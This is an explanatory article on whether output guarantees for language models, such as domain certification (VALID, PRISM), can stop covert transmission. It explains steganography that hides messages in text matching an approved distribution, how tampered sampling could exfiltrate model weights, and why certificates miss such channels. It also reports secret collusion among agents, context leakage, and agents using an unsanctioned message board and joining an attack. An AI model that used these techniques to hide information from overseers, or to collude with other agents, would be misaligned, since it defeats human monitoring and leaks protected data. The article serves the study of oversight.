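# Can distribution-level output guarantees stop covert transmission of forbidden information?

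## What is an output guarantee, and what is covert transmission?

An output guarantee for a language model is a proved limit on how likely the model is to produce any given text. Covert transmission means passing information inside messages that look innocent to everyone except a reader who knows how to extract it. Organisations that deploy language models could use an output guarantee to limit the chance that a health advice service gives instructions for tax fraud, or that an assistant with access to confidential files repeats them to strangers. Whether the same guarantee would stop somebody from hiding the confidential facts in text that looks permitted is a separate, harder question. The answer depends on the fact that a request has many acceptable responses, and something has to determine which one the model produces.

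### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Most systems sample in this way because always taking the most probable token tends to produce generic, repetitive text.

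To draw a token, a program lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "all" covers the stretch up to 0.44, "the" the stretch from there to 0.77, and so on. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains that number, so 0.60 gives "the". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two common methods, in which the model computes the probabilities and a separate routine then picks a token using numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. Sampling is honest when each token is drawn at random from the model's stated probabilities and no party chooses the outcome.

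The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.5 after "all", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. Even an ordinary text of 200 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of only 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Such small probabilities are easier to handle in bits, using the negative base-2 logarithm. A probability of 1/2 is one bit of surprise, 1/4 is two bits, and the 200-token text comes to 200 bits.

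Entropy is the average of that surprise over everything the model might produce, or the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The four candidates above have 1.75 bits, a little less than the 2 bits of four equally likely words. Operators can reduce entropy by lowering a setting called temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to about 0.95, and the entropy drops to roughly 0.3 bits. At zero entropy the next token is certain, so there is no choice between tokens that could carry a hidden message.

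### Judging one text and bounding all of them

Most safeguards on model output are filters, which use a set of rules or a second model to pass or block each finished text. Filters work well enough against forbidden facts stated in plain words, but they have a basic weakness when the reader holds a decoding key. *LLM Censorship* (2023) describes this weakness formally. If a forbidden text is put through a reversible transformation, such as encryption, a reader who can undo the transformation gets the content back, so a filter meant to block that content should block the transformed text too. But a harmless-looking output might be the transformed version of some forbidden text, and the filter cannot rule that out without information about which transformations the reader can reverse. The argument concerns what a filter can verify in principle, and does not show that any particular model hides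 anything.

A guarantee on the distribution concerns the probabilities with which a system produces its texts, before any text has appeared. One form is domain certification. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) proves a ceiling on the probability of each text that holds for every possible prompt, including malicious ones. This ceiling is called a certificate. Ideally, it would be set relative to the approved distribution, the probability distribution over texts that counts as normal output for the task. Nobody has that distribution, so a guide model trained only on permitted material is used instead.

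Comparing a deployed model with a guide model requires some measure of the distance between two distributions, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose the guide model gives a certain text a probability of 1 in 100,000, while the deployed model gives it 1 in 100. Lump all other texts together as "anything else". Two measures then give very different readings:

- Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the deployed model's outputs. The suspicious text contributes 0.01 × log₂ 1,000, about 0.100 bits. Everything else contributes about −0.014, for a total near 0.085 bits.
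- Maximum divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio for any single text. Here that is log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits.

If the deployed model produces a text a thousand times too often but the text is still rare, the average barely changes. The maximum depends only on the most overproduced text. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places both in one family of measures, with relative entropy at order 1 and maximum divergence at order infinity, and shows that the value never falls as the order rises. A cap on the maximum therefore also caps the average, but the reverse does not hold. Emde and colleagues build on the maximum because they want a limit for each text separately. A maximum divergence of 3 bits means that no text is more than eight times as likely from the deployed model as from the guide.

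### Prisoners, bills and hidden bits

The standard picture of covert transmission is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices are in separate cells, and the warden lets them exchange messages on condition that he can read everything. To plan an escape, they need messages that seem harmless to the warden but carry a second meaning for each other. Cryptographers call this kind of hiding steganography.

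The problem arose in treaty verification. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes systems for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban, in which a third party, the "host", receives the means to decrypt the traffic and confirm that it contains only the agreed message. In Simmons's toy example, every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds the text he expected, but the receiver also learns one bit from which form the sender chose. Simmons observes that the host is still technically right that the message hides nothing.

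Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a similar problem in computer systems ten years before the prisoners' problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson's list of possible leaks includes a file left where the owner can find it, the amount on the bill, and the program's effect on how busy the machine is. He used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the effect on the machine's load. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that could be misused. Later writers use "covert channel" more loosely.

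A language model's answer resembles the bill in Lampson's analysis. The overseer cannot block the answer, because it is the service, and its form leaves some room to hide information. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. For covert channels, he suggested accepting some leakage and bounding it as a less demanding alternative to closing them.

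The same three parties turn up in all these cases, whatever the technology:

- The sender is whatever chooses the output and may want to pass on forbidden information. It can be a model, a tampered server or a person writing prompts.
- The receiver is the colluding reader, who knows how to extract the hidden message.
- The overseer sets the guarantee and inspects the outputs, as the warden does.

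Forbidden information means facts that the overseer does not want the receiver to learn, however they are worded. If a guarantee only prevents certain sentences, other sentences can still convey those facts.

Capacity is the largest number of bits that a sender can transmit reliably per use of the channel. Suppose the sender and the receiver agree that a text with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1, and the sender is free to write either. If every text arrives unchanged, the capacity is 1 bit per text. Now suppose an editor adds or drops a word in 11% of texts, chosen at random, and the receiver doesn't know which. The uncertainty this adds is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time, which is 0.5 bits, so the capacity falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per text. A thousand texts can still carry nearly 500 bits with very few errors if the sender spreads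 the message across them with enough redundancy. The capacity reaches zero only when the editor changes half of the texts. Lampson had made the same point about machine load, noting that a noisy channel still works, though slowly, as long as the program has some effect on the system, however small.

### Where the secret and the choice come in

A sender must know the secret and be able to influence some choice that the receiver can observe. In a language model, the knowledge and the influence can enter at three places, and not necessarily at the same one.

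**The weights** are the numbers that training fixes inside the model. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) calls the knowledge they contain "global". In its example, a model has absorbed inside information about investments from its training data and passes it to a user in innocuous text, past an output monitor. The model itself is the sender, and its weights can supply both the secret and the tendency to pick one wording over another.

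**The prompt or context.** The prompt is what a user types. The context is everything the model is given, including stored documents and the operator's instructions. Motwani and colleagues call this "local" knowledge. A secret can be in the context without having been in the training data, and it can leak without anyone planning a message. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number, then gave them unrelated, harmless requests. All eight refused direct attempts to extract the number. Yet decoding programs that had learned each model's output patterns recovered two-digit numbers without error from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and complete four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases.

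These are best-case figures for the attacker, who had to know the length of the number, and two of the eight models leaked nothing above chance at four digits or more. Still, the mechanism is a problem for any judge that evaluates one text at a time, because the number in the context shifted the odds among answers that were each harmless on their own.

**The random draws.** A server that runs the model also runs the random number generator. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over such a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary replies. The attacker can encode the weights in the choice of random numbers, without changing the probabilities or passing the weights through the model as data. In the example with four candidates, choosing 0.20 or 0.60 as the random number selects "all" or "the", both of which are normal words there.

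Simmons had found the same opening in digital signatures. ElGamal's signature scheme uses a fresh random number for each signature, and Simmons put the hidden message in place of that number. The signature still passes every check, and a receiver who shares the signer's secret key can read the message.

How much a guarantee can stop depends on which of these places the sender controls. A certificate that holds for every prompt accounts for a hostile user by design, but capping each text's probability does not by itself limit what the user can learn. A sender in the weights may know secrets that no overseer can list. A bound that assumes honest sampling does not apply to a server that picks its own random numbers, because the texts no longer come from the distribution in the proof. Real cases can combine these places. For example, a tampered random number generator could transmit a secret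 from the context.

### When agents exchange text

Covert transmission becomes more pressing when agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) read and act on each other's output. Motwani and colleagues warn that such agents could share private data or coordinate on unwanted behaviour while a monitor sees only ordinary messages.

Agents have already communicated against their operator's intentions, though by cruder means. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform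 for sharing AI models.

The board consisted of directories that the agents created in the cache of a package repository, an internal store from which they could install software. Any agent with permission to install packages could write there, and the repository's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. The board was an unguarded side channel, close to the storage channels on Lampson's list. The agents did not have to hide messages in permitted-looking text to use it, and no guarantee on a model's text output covers it. To close this channel, an overseer has to isolate the shared software.

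## What do current guarantees promise, and how well do they perform?

Guarantees that compare a deployed model with a reference model trained on permitted material began as an answer to a copyright problem. Emde and colleagues adapted the method to keep a model on topic, and a second group improved on their results in 2026. The protection these guarantees give depends heavily on the reference model and on the forbidden texts chosen for testing.

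### A limit on copying

A model trained on a large collection of books or images can reproduce parts of it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a standard called near access-freeness. They based it on US copyright law, under which a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. For each protected work C, the standard requires a "safe" model trained without access to C. The deployed model p meets the standard at level k if, for every prompt x and every work C, its maximum divergence from the safe model is at most k bits. This means that p is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output.

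Adding up these limits gives the same limit for any set of outputs E, such as all texts substantially similar to C:

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x)

If the safe model would produce a passage close to C by accident with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, and k is 10 bits, then the deployed model produces it with probability at most 2⁻²⁹⁰. The limit doesn't prevent copying when the prompt contains the passage, because even the safe model will probably repeat it on request. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for what a user pastes into it.

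Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model assigns each text the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up to sum to 1. In their example, each half-model reproduces a different memorised work half of the time and otherwise writes ordinary text, which both produce equally often. Neither half-model produces the other's memorised work, so the combined model produces neither work. Ordinary texts become twice as likely as before, so k is 1 bit.

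A second algorithm, CP-k, draws outputs from an ordinary model and rejects each one until it finds one whose probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model. To test CP-k on an image generator, Vyas and colleagues added copies of two pictures to the training data until the copies made up about 2% of it. CP-k discarded 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled copied either picture.

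The guarantee can be too weak to prevent copying because k can vary with the prompt. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the split-data method can still reproduce a training text word for word. The proof uses a contrived training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given that description as a prompt, the half-model that holds the work outputs it with probability 1, while the other half-model gives the same text a tiny probability, say 10⁻⁵⁰. Taking the lower value for each text leaves 10⁻⁵⁰ for this one and zero for all others. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 then makes the combined model output the work with probability 1. This is consistent with the theorem because k for that prompt is about 166 bits, a limit too loose to prevent copying. Cohen also showed that even when a small k is fixed for all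 prompts, the model can leak up to k bits per query, which adds up over repeated queries.

Vyas and colleagues distinguish copyright from privacy. An output that reveals a person's medical diagnosis can do harm however it is worded, even if it leaks only a few bits. Copyright protects only the expression, so a few leaked bits hardly matter. Covert transmission resembles the privacy case.

### Certificates for single texts and for whole domains

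Emde and colleagues wanted to prevent a different kind of failure, in which a user manipulates a specialised service into doing something else. They divide all possible texts into a target domain, such as answers to health questions, and everything outside it. Outside the target domain, they mark a forbidden set F of texts that somebody would want to extract or that could do harm. For a medical service, F includes a recipe for tax fraud but not "The sky is blue" repeated three times, although both are equally off topic. A love poem might belong in F because the operator doesn't want to pay for generating it.

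An atomic certificate is an upper bound ε_y on the probability that the model outputs a particular text y, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single bound ε that applies to each text in the forbidden set F, so it must be at least as large as the atomic certificate of every text in F.

No one can check a domain certificate in full, because no one can list every forbidden text. Emde and colleagues compute atomic certificates for a finite dataset of forbidden texts and use the largest as ε. This bound is proved for the texts in the dataset but is an estimate for all other forbidden texts, and a single unlisted text with a larger atomic certificate would make it too low.

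The domain certificate also limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, which is weaker than limiting the probability of getting any forbidden text. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden text would be expected to appear at most about 0.3 times. If the forbidden set holds 1,000 texts, their limits add up to 10⁻⁶ per request, which would allow about 300 forbidden responses a year. Real forbidden sets are far larger, because the same instructions can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Emde and colleagues note that summing over the whole forbidden set F would give the stronger guarantee, but they have no practical way to compute that sum.

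### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, adapts CP-k. It combines a capable general model L with the guide model G, which is usually much smaller. For a prompt x, the steps are:

1. Draw a complete response y from L.
2. Count its tokens, N.
3. Compute log₂ of L(y|x) / G(y), the number of bits by which L's probability for the response exceeds G's.
4. If the result is at most k × N, return y to the user.
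5. Otherwise discard y and start again. After T failed attempts, return "Abstained".

The threshold k sets how far L's probability may exceed G's, in bits per token. The limit is per token because small differences multiply over a long text, so a fixed limit on the total gap would reject long on-topic responses. Emde and colleagues give the example of an on-topic response whose tokens each have probability 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G, a gap of 1 bit per token. The tokens of an off-topic response each have probability 0.1 under L and 0.01 under G, a gap of about 3.3 bits per token. With k = 2, VALID accepts the on-topic response and rejects the off-topic one, whatever their length.

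VALID's guarantee holds for every prompt because VALID differs from the copyright method, CP-k, in two ways. First, G does not take the prompt as input, so a user cannot raise G's probability for a text by asking for it. Second, VALID abstains after T failed attempts, whereas CP-k keeps sampling until a text passes. When a prompt leads to rejection almost every time, CP-k's repeated sampling makes the few passing texts much more likely than one would expect from the threshold.

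### The proof

Write M(y|x) for the probability that the whole system, including the rejections, returns y when given x. The theorem is:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof starts with a fixed prompt x and a text y of N tokens. The test result for y depends only on L(y|x), G(y), k and N, so y either always passes or always fails for this prompt.

If y fails, the system never returns it. M(y|x) is then zero, and the bound holds.

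An output y passes the test only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). The system returns y on attempt t only if it rejected all earlier draws and L then draws y. The probability of reaching attempt t is at most 1, so the probability of returning y on that attempt is at most L(y|x). Each attempt therefore adds at most 2^(kN) · G(y) to the total probability of returning y, and T attempts add at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound is the same for every prompt x because x does not appear in it.

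The proof assumes that the server samples honestly, so that the probability of drawing y equals L(y|x). Emde and colleagues treat this as true by definition, but it can be false on a tampered server. Suppose that k = 0, T = 1, and L and G both give y a probability of one in a million. The certificate then allows y in at most one in a million requests on average. But a server that picks its own random numbers can make L output y every time, and y will always pass the test, because the test uses the probabilities that L and G assign to y and does not measure how often y appears. VALID would still restrict which texts such a server can send, but not how often it sends them.

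### Reading the numbers

A certificate can set a very low ceiling on a response's probability without restricting that response. In the example with k = 2, a 50-token off-topic response has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under L and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under G, and with T = 1 its ceiling is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ceiling for a 50-token on-topic response is about 10⁻³⁵, far above the 10⁻⁵⁰ that L gives it, so the certificate does not restrict it. Almost any specific long text is improbable, so a ceiling like 10⁻¹⁰ would mean little if users sent only ordinary prompts. The ceiling is useful because it also applies to hostile prompts, such as an instruction to repeat a text word for word, which could otherwise raise the probability close to 1.

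Emde and colleagues therefore also report a constriction ratio, which divides L's probability for a text under an ordinary prompt by the certified ceiling. The off-topic response above has a ratio of 10²⁰.

If a prompt makes L too likely to produce a forbidden text, the gap between L and G exceeds the threshold and VALID rejects the text. An attacker therefore has to find a prompt that makes the text likely, but not so likely that VALID rejects it, and no prompt can get past the ceiling. Emde and colleagues expect this to be harder than attacking L directly, because the attacker usually has no access to G.

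### The medical experiment

The most detailed test was on medical question answering. L was Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. G was a model with 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset built from biomedical research, and then trained it further on L's answers. The forbidden texts came from SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions and answers, with medical topics removed.

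At k = 5.35, the threshold that best separated the two groups, VALID rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and 1% of the medical ones. The median constriction ratio for off-topic texts was 10¹⁹. So G can be a poor medical assistant and still work well as a guide, as long as it gives off-topic text much lower probabilities.

Reaching a chosen ε means rejecting more acceptable answers, because k must be low enough for the single worst text in the forbidden dataset. A domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of acceptable medical answers. Allowing five attempts (T = 5) roughly halved the share of acceptable answers rejected for thresholds above 2, while raising the ceiling only fivefold.

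Emde and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness with PubMedQA questions. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right answer from yes, no and maybe, and VALID accepted the dataset's written explanation at the required ε. L scored 73.4% without a certificate, and the score fell to 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰. The test measures whether the system would let a good reference answer through, not the quality of the answers it would write itself.

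The results were much weaker on medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The system scored 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate excludes nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. G was not trained on questions in this style, so it assigned low probabilities to many legitimate answers, and VALID rejected them. Emde and colleagues think training G on similar material would help, but they did not test this.

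### Starting from a pretrained guide

G's limited training is the weakness that Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, set out to fix. Specialised services often have little data of their own, and a model trained from scratch on a small dataset learns style and vocabulary better than meaning. Their method, PRISM, starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters. A general model has the opposite problem, since it gives high probabilities to text on all sorts of topics. PRISM therefore trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones, using one of four loss functions (the quantity that training tries to reduce):

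- Gradient ascent raises the probability of medical answers and directly lowers the probability of the others.
- Negative preference optimisation does the same, but compares the guide with a fixed reference model. The downward push fades once a non-medical answer has become much less likely than it was under the reference.
- Direct preference optimisation pairs a medical answer with a non-medical one and trains the guide to favour the medical one, again relative to a reference model.
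- Binary classification drops text probabilities altogether. The guide gives each answer a single score, high for medical and low for non-medical.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the certified PubMedQA benchmark with all four versions and with the original VALID guide, using the checkpoint that Emde and colleagues released.

| Guide | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
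| VALID, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, negative preference optimisation | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, direct preference optimisation | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, binary classification | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The classifier version lost almost nothing at either level. It also did well on real conversations from two collections that Zhang and colleagues kept out of its training. On one of these collections, VALID could provide a meaningful certificate only by rejecting more than half of the legitimate medical answers.

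The classifier's advantage comes with a drawback that the benchmark does not show. The proof of the ceiling works for any positive number G(y), so each text still gets a valid certificate, but the scores are no longer probabilities that sum to 1 over all texts. The certificate therefore no longer shows how far the system is from a distribution of permitted text, and adding up the ceilings no longer gives a useful limit for a large set of texts. The lack of that constraint probably also helps explain why the classifier gets the same result at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, since training can push the scores of medical and non-medical text arbitrarily far apart.

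### Why the two VALID results differ

VALID's score at 10⁻¹⁰ is 47.7% in one paper and 0.4% in the other. The difference most likely comes from the set of forbidden texts. The general model is very unlikely to be the reason, since the scores without a certificate are nearly equal.

A domain certificate depends on the worst text in the test set, so one example can force k down for every answer. Suppose every forbidden text in a set has 20 tokens and G gives the most probable one a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Certifying the set at 10⁻⁵ (about 2⁻¹⁷) with T = 1 then requires k to be at most 4.2. Adding a forbidden text of the same length to which G gives 2⁻⁶⁰ lowers that limit to 2.2. VALID then starts rejecting every medical answer with a gap between those two values, even though G and L have not changed.

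Emde and colleagues used only SQuAD, whose answers are excerpts from encyclopedia articles. Zhang and colleagues used a broader mix that also included real and synthetic chatbot conversations, which are more likely to contain text resembling a medical answer. They do not specify which texts they used to set ε in the benchmark, so this explanation is unconfirmed. An ε is hard to interpret without a description of the forbidden texts used to set it, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

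### Fluent text that should not pass

Zhang and colleagues also tested forbidden text that looks like permitted text. They reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. They measured how well each guide separated true from false, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VALID scored 0.80, below the 0.84 that Llama-3.2-1B scored with no special training. The PRISM classifier scored highest, at 0.92.

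The certificates were much weaker for the false medical answers than for ordinary off-topic text. The classifier's median constriction ratio, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 3,217 to 6, and VALID's fell from 155 to 2. A text that carries a hidden message could be even harder to separate, because it can be fluent, on topic and true.

Text on the wrong subject can pass if it has the right style. When Zhang and colleagues set mathematics problems in clinical stories, VALID at its best threshold accepted 14% of them and wrongly rejected 17% of real medical answers. The PRISM classifier made no mistakes on this test, so better guides can fix some failures of this kind.

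### Guarantees that measure harm directly

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks upper and lower limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt, rather than a ceiling for each text. Calculating that probability exactly would require going through every possible output. Ordinary sampling doesn't help much with well-behaved models, because harmful responses are so rare that the sample usually contains none and the lower limit stays at zero. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful outputs to find them, and still produces a rigorous lower limit.

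*Lumos* (2025) certifies behaviour over randomly sampled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With 50 jailbreaks for each of ten prompts, the certified minimum probability of a safe response from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ranged from 0 to 0.68. Both approaches address how likely harm is overall, which VALID does not. But their results cover only one prompt or a sample of prompts, while VALID's ceiling covers all prompts. They also need a way to judge whether a response is harmful, and a harmless-looking response with a hidden message would count as safe.

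Cohen's replacement for near access-freeness limits what the model can learn. It relies on differential privacy, which adds randomness during training so that no single item in the data can change the resulting model much. Cohen proved that if each protected work influences at most one item, users who would not have copied a work without the model's help are unlikely to copy it with the model. Cohen considers preparing tens of thousands of suitable items feasible but expensive, and preparing enough to train a large general model from scratch hopeless.

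### What the certificates are meant to stop

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID cannot check whether an answer fits the question, because G does not see the prompt. For a tax service, "Once a year" is a fine answer to how often a tax report is due, but VALID might also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. Training L to repeat part of the question in its answer would help, because a sentence about showers would be unlikely under G, the tax service's guide. PRISM has the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues leave prompt-aware guides to future work.

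VALID also depends on how closely G matches the ideal distribution of permitted text. A small guide may not distinguish between two similar sentences with opposite meanings, so Emde and colleagues do not expect VALID to make a model's answers correct or well intentioned. A user might also try to raise G's probability by having L copy a carefully chosen string into its response. Emde and colleagues consider this unlikely to work for something like bomb-making instructions, which are absent from G's training data. Running G and drawing up to T responses requires extra computation, although G is far smaller than L. Deploying G alone would avoid this, but it performs much worse.

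Both papers are about users who write adversarial prompts to get off-topic or harmful text from a model. Neither claims to stop a sender and a receiver from colluding. A colluding sender doesn't need off-topic text, because it can pass information through its choice among ordinary medical answers. VALID deliberately sets loose ceilings for those answers so that legitimate users can get them. How much information can leak through them has to be calculated separately.

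## Can text that follows the approved distribution exactly hide a message?

Yes, a sender can produce every permitted text exactly as often as the approved distribution requires and still pass a message in each one. The sender chooses among the permitted texts using an encrypted message instead of randomness, and the encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that this works under very general conditions. Recent experiments with language models come close to the theoretical limit on how much hidden information such text can hold.

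### Sixteen sentences and a four-bit message

Suppose a health advice service ends each answer with one of sixteen approved sentences, such as "Drink plenty of water and rest" or "See a doctor if the fever lasts". All sixteen are equally likely. They are numbered from 0 to 15, or 0000 to 1111 in binary.

The sender wants to tell the receiver which of sixteen diagnoses a patient has, which takes four bits. Here the message is 1011. The two agreed beforehand on a secret key of four random bits, 0110. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. That gives 1101, which is 13 in decimal, so the patient's answer ends with sentence 13. The receiver compares 1101 with the key in the same way and recovers 1011.

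The overseer knows the method but not the key. For any message, each of the sixteen possible keys produces a different sentence. The keys are equally likely, so each sentence has probability 1/16, exactly as in the approved distribution. The relative entropy and maximum divergence between the output and approved distributions are therefore both zero. Sentence 13 is equally likely under every diagnosis, so the overseer learns nothing about the diagnosis from seeing it. The receiver uses the key to recover all four bits.

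The sender has to encrypt the message because real messages are rarely uniformly distributed. If nine patients in ten had diagnosis 1011 and the sender didn't encrypt it, sentence 11 would end 90% of the answers. The sender also needs a fresh key each time, because with a fixed key the most common diagnosis would always produce the same sentence, and the overseer would see it far too often.

A guarantee on the average distribution cannot stop this sender, even at its strictest setting. Near access-freeness and domain certification both limit how far a text's probability may exceed its probability under the reference model, but this sender never makes a text more likely than the reference model does. An overseer who counted how often each text appears could catch a tampered server that kept repeating one text, but this sender's texts appear as often as the approved distribution predicts.

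The match depends on averaging over the key as well as the message. With both fixed, sentence 13 has probability 1, sixteen times its approved probability. If the approved probabilities had to hold for every combination of message and key, the choice of sentence could not depend on the message, and the receiver would learn nothing. Checking each message separately while still averaging over keys would not prevent hidden messages, because the sixteen-sentence method passes that check too. For a per-secret guarantee to work, the key must therefore count as one of the sender's secrets.

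### Two definitions of undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the overseer's job as a statistical test to decide whether a text came from C, the distribution of innocent texts, or S, the distribution the sender produces when hiding messages. Cachin calls a method ε-secure if the relative entropy D(C‖S), an average over innocent texts, is at most ε.

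When ε = 0, the distributions are identical and the method is perfectly secure. An overseer who reads the text can then detect a hidden message no better than one who guesses without reading it, however much computing power they have. The sixteen-sentence example encrypts its message with a one-time pad, which is Cachin's first example of perfect security.

For a small positive ε, the definition limits how well any test can detect hidden messages. If the overseer never accuses an innocent sender, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε), or about 93% for ε = 0.1. Small differences add up over many texts, so for 100 independent texts with the same ε, the minimum chance of a miss falls to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At ε = 0, the minimum stays at 100% however many texts the overseer collects.

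Cachin warns that a prisoner who sends random bits has perfect security only if innocent prisoners also send random bits, and "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The result therefore depends on how accurately innocent text can be described, and nobody has an accurate description of human letters. Describing innocent text is much easier for a sender who uses a language model, because innocent output is by definition text drawn from the model's probabilities, which a computer can calculate.

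Perfect security with a one-time pad uses up one bit of key for every bit of message. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) avoids this by requiring only that no efficient test can distinguish texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones. In its definition of security, the overseer knows the hiding method and the distribution of innocent texts, and may choose the messages to hide. The overseer then receives either texts that carry those messages or ordinary texts of the same length, and has to guess which.

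The overseer's advantage is the difference between its probability of answering "hidden" when there is a message and when there is none. A method is secure if every overseer with realistic computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. This is weaker than Cachin's perfect security, because an overseer with unlimited time could try every key. In return, a short key can protect a very long series of messages.

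### The existence theorem

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure hiding exists if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and ordinary encryption with a shared key depends on such functions. Anyone who trusts that kind of encryption therefore has to accept that undetectable hiding is possible too. The theorem covers almost any kind of communication, and Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, point out that a "document" in their model could even be a pause between spoken words. It does have conditions:

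- The sender and the receiver share a secret key.
- The sender can draw as many samples as needed from the distribution of innocent texts, given what has already gone before.
- The texts keep some unpredictability. Hopper and colleagues state this in terms of minimum entropy, which is the surprise, in bits, of the single most likely text.
- The texts reach the receiver unaltered. An overseer who rewrites them is a different problem.
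- The cryptography stays secure against somebody who can sample from the channel. This excludes contrived channels whose messages would help to break the encryption.

Language models satisfy the sampling condition unusually well. Hopper and colleagues worry that a human source may be unable to give independent answers to the same question, which an overseer could exploit. But a program can return a language model to the same context and sample from it any number of times.

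The shared key is not essential. *Public Key Steganography* shows how a sender can use a key published by the receiver to hide messages that only the receiver can find. It also shows how two parties can agree on a secret key through innocent-looking messages. Preventing the sender and receiver from meeting in advance therefore does not prevent hiding. Two parties with no shared secret cannot hide messages from an overseer with unlimited computing power, so the public-key version always relies on computational assumptions.

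The proof starts with a method that hides a single bit. The key assigns a secret label, 0 or 1, to every possible text, as if by tossing a fair coin for each. To hide a 1, the sender draws a text from the approved distribution and sends it if its label is 1. Otherwise, the sender draws a second text and sends that one whatever its label.

The output still follows the approved distribution. A text with approved probability p can be sent in two ways. It can be the first draw and have the right label, which has probability p × 1/2, or it can be the second draw after a first draw with the wrong label, which has probability 1/2 × p. These probabilities add up to p.

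The receiver reads the label and gets the right bit more than half of the time. The first draw is right half of the time. When it is wrong, the second draw is right half of the time if it differs from the first. With the sixteen sentences, the chance of a correct bit is 1/2 + 1/4 × 15/16, or about 73%. The sender repeats the bit over many texts, each with a fresh label, and the receiver takes the majority. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The theorem requires the source to be somewhat unpredictable because, if it always produced the same text, the chance of a correct bit would stay at 50% and the method would fail.

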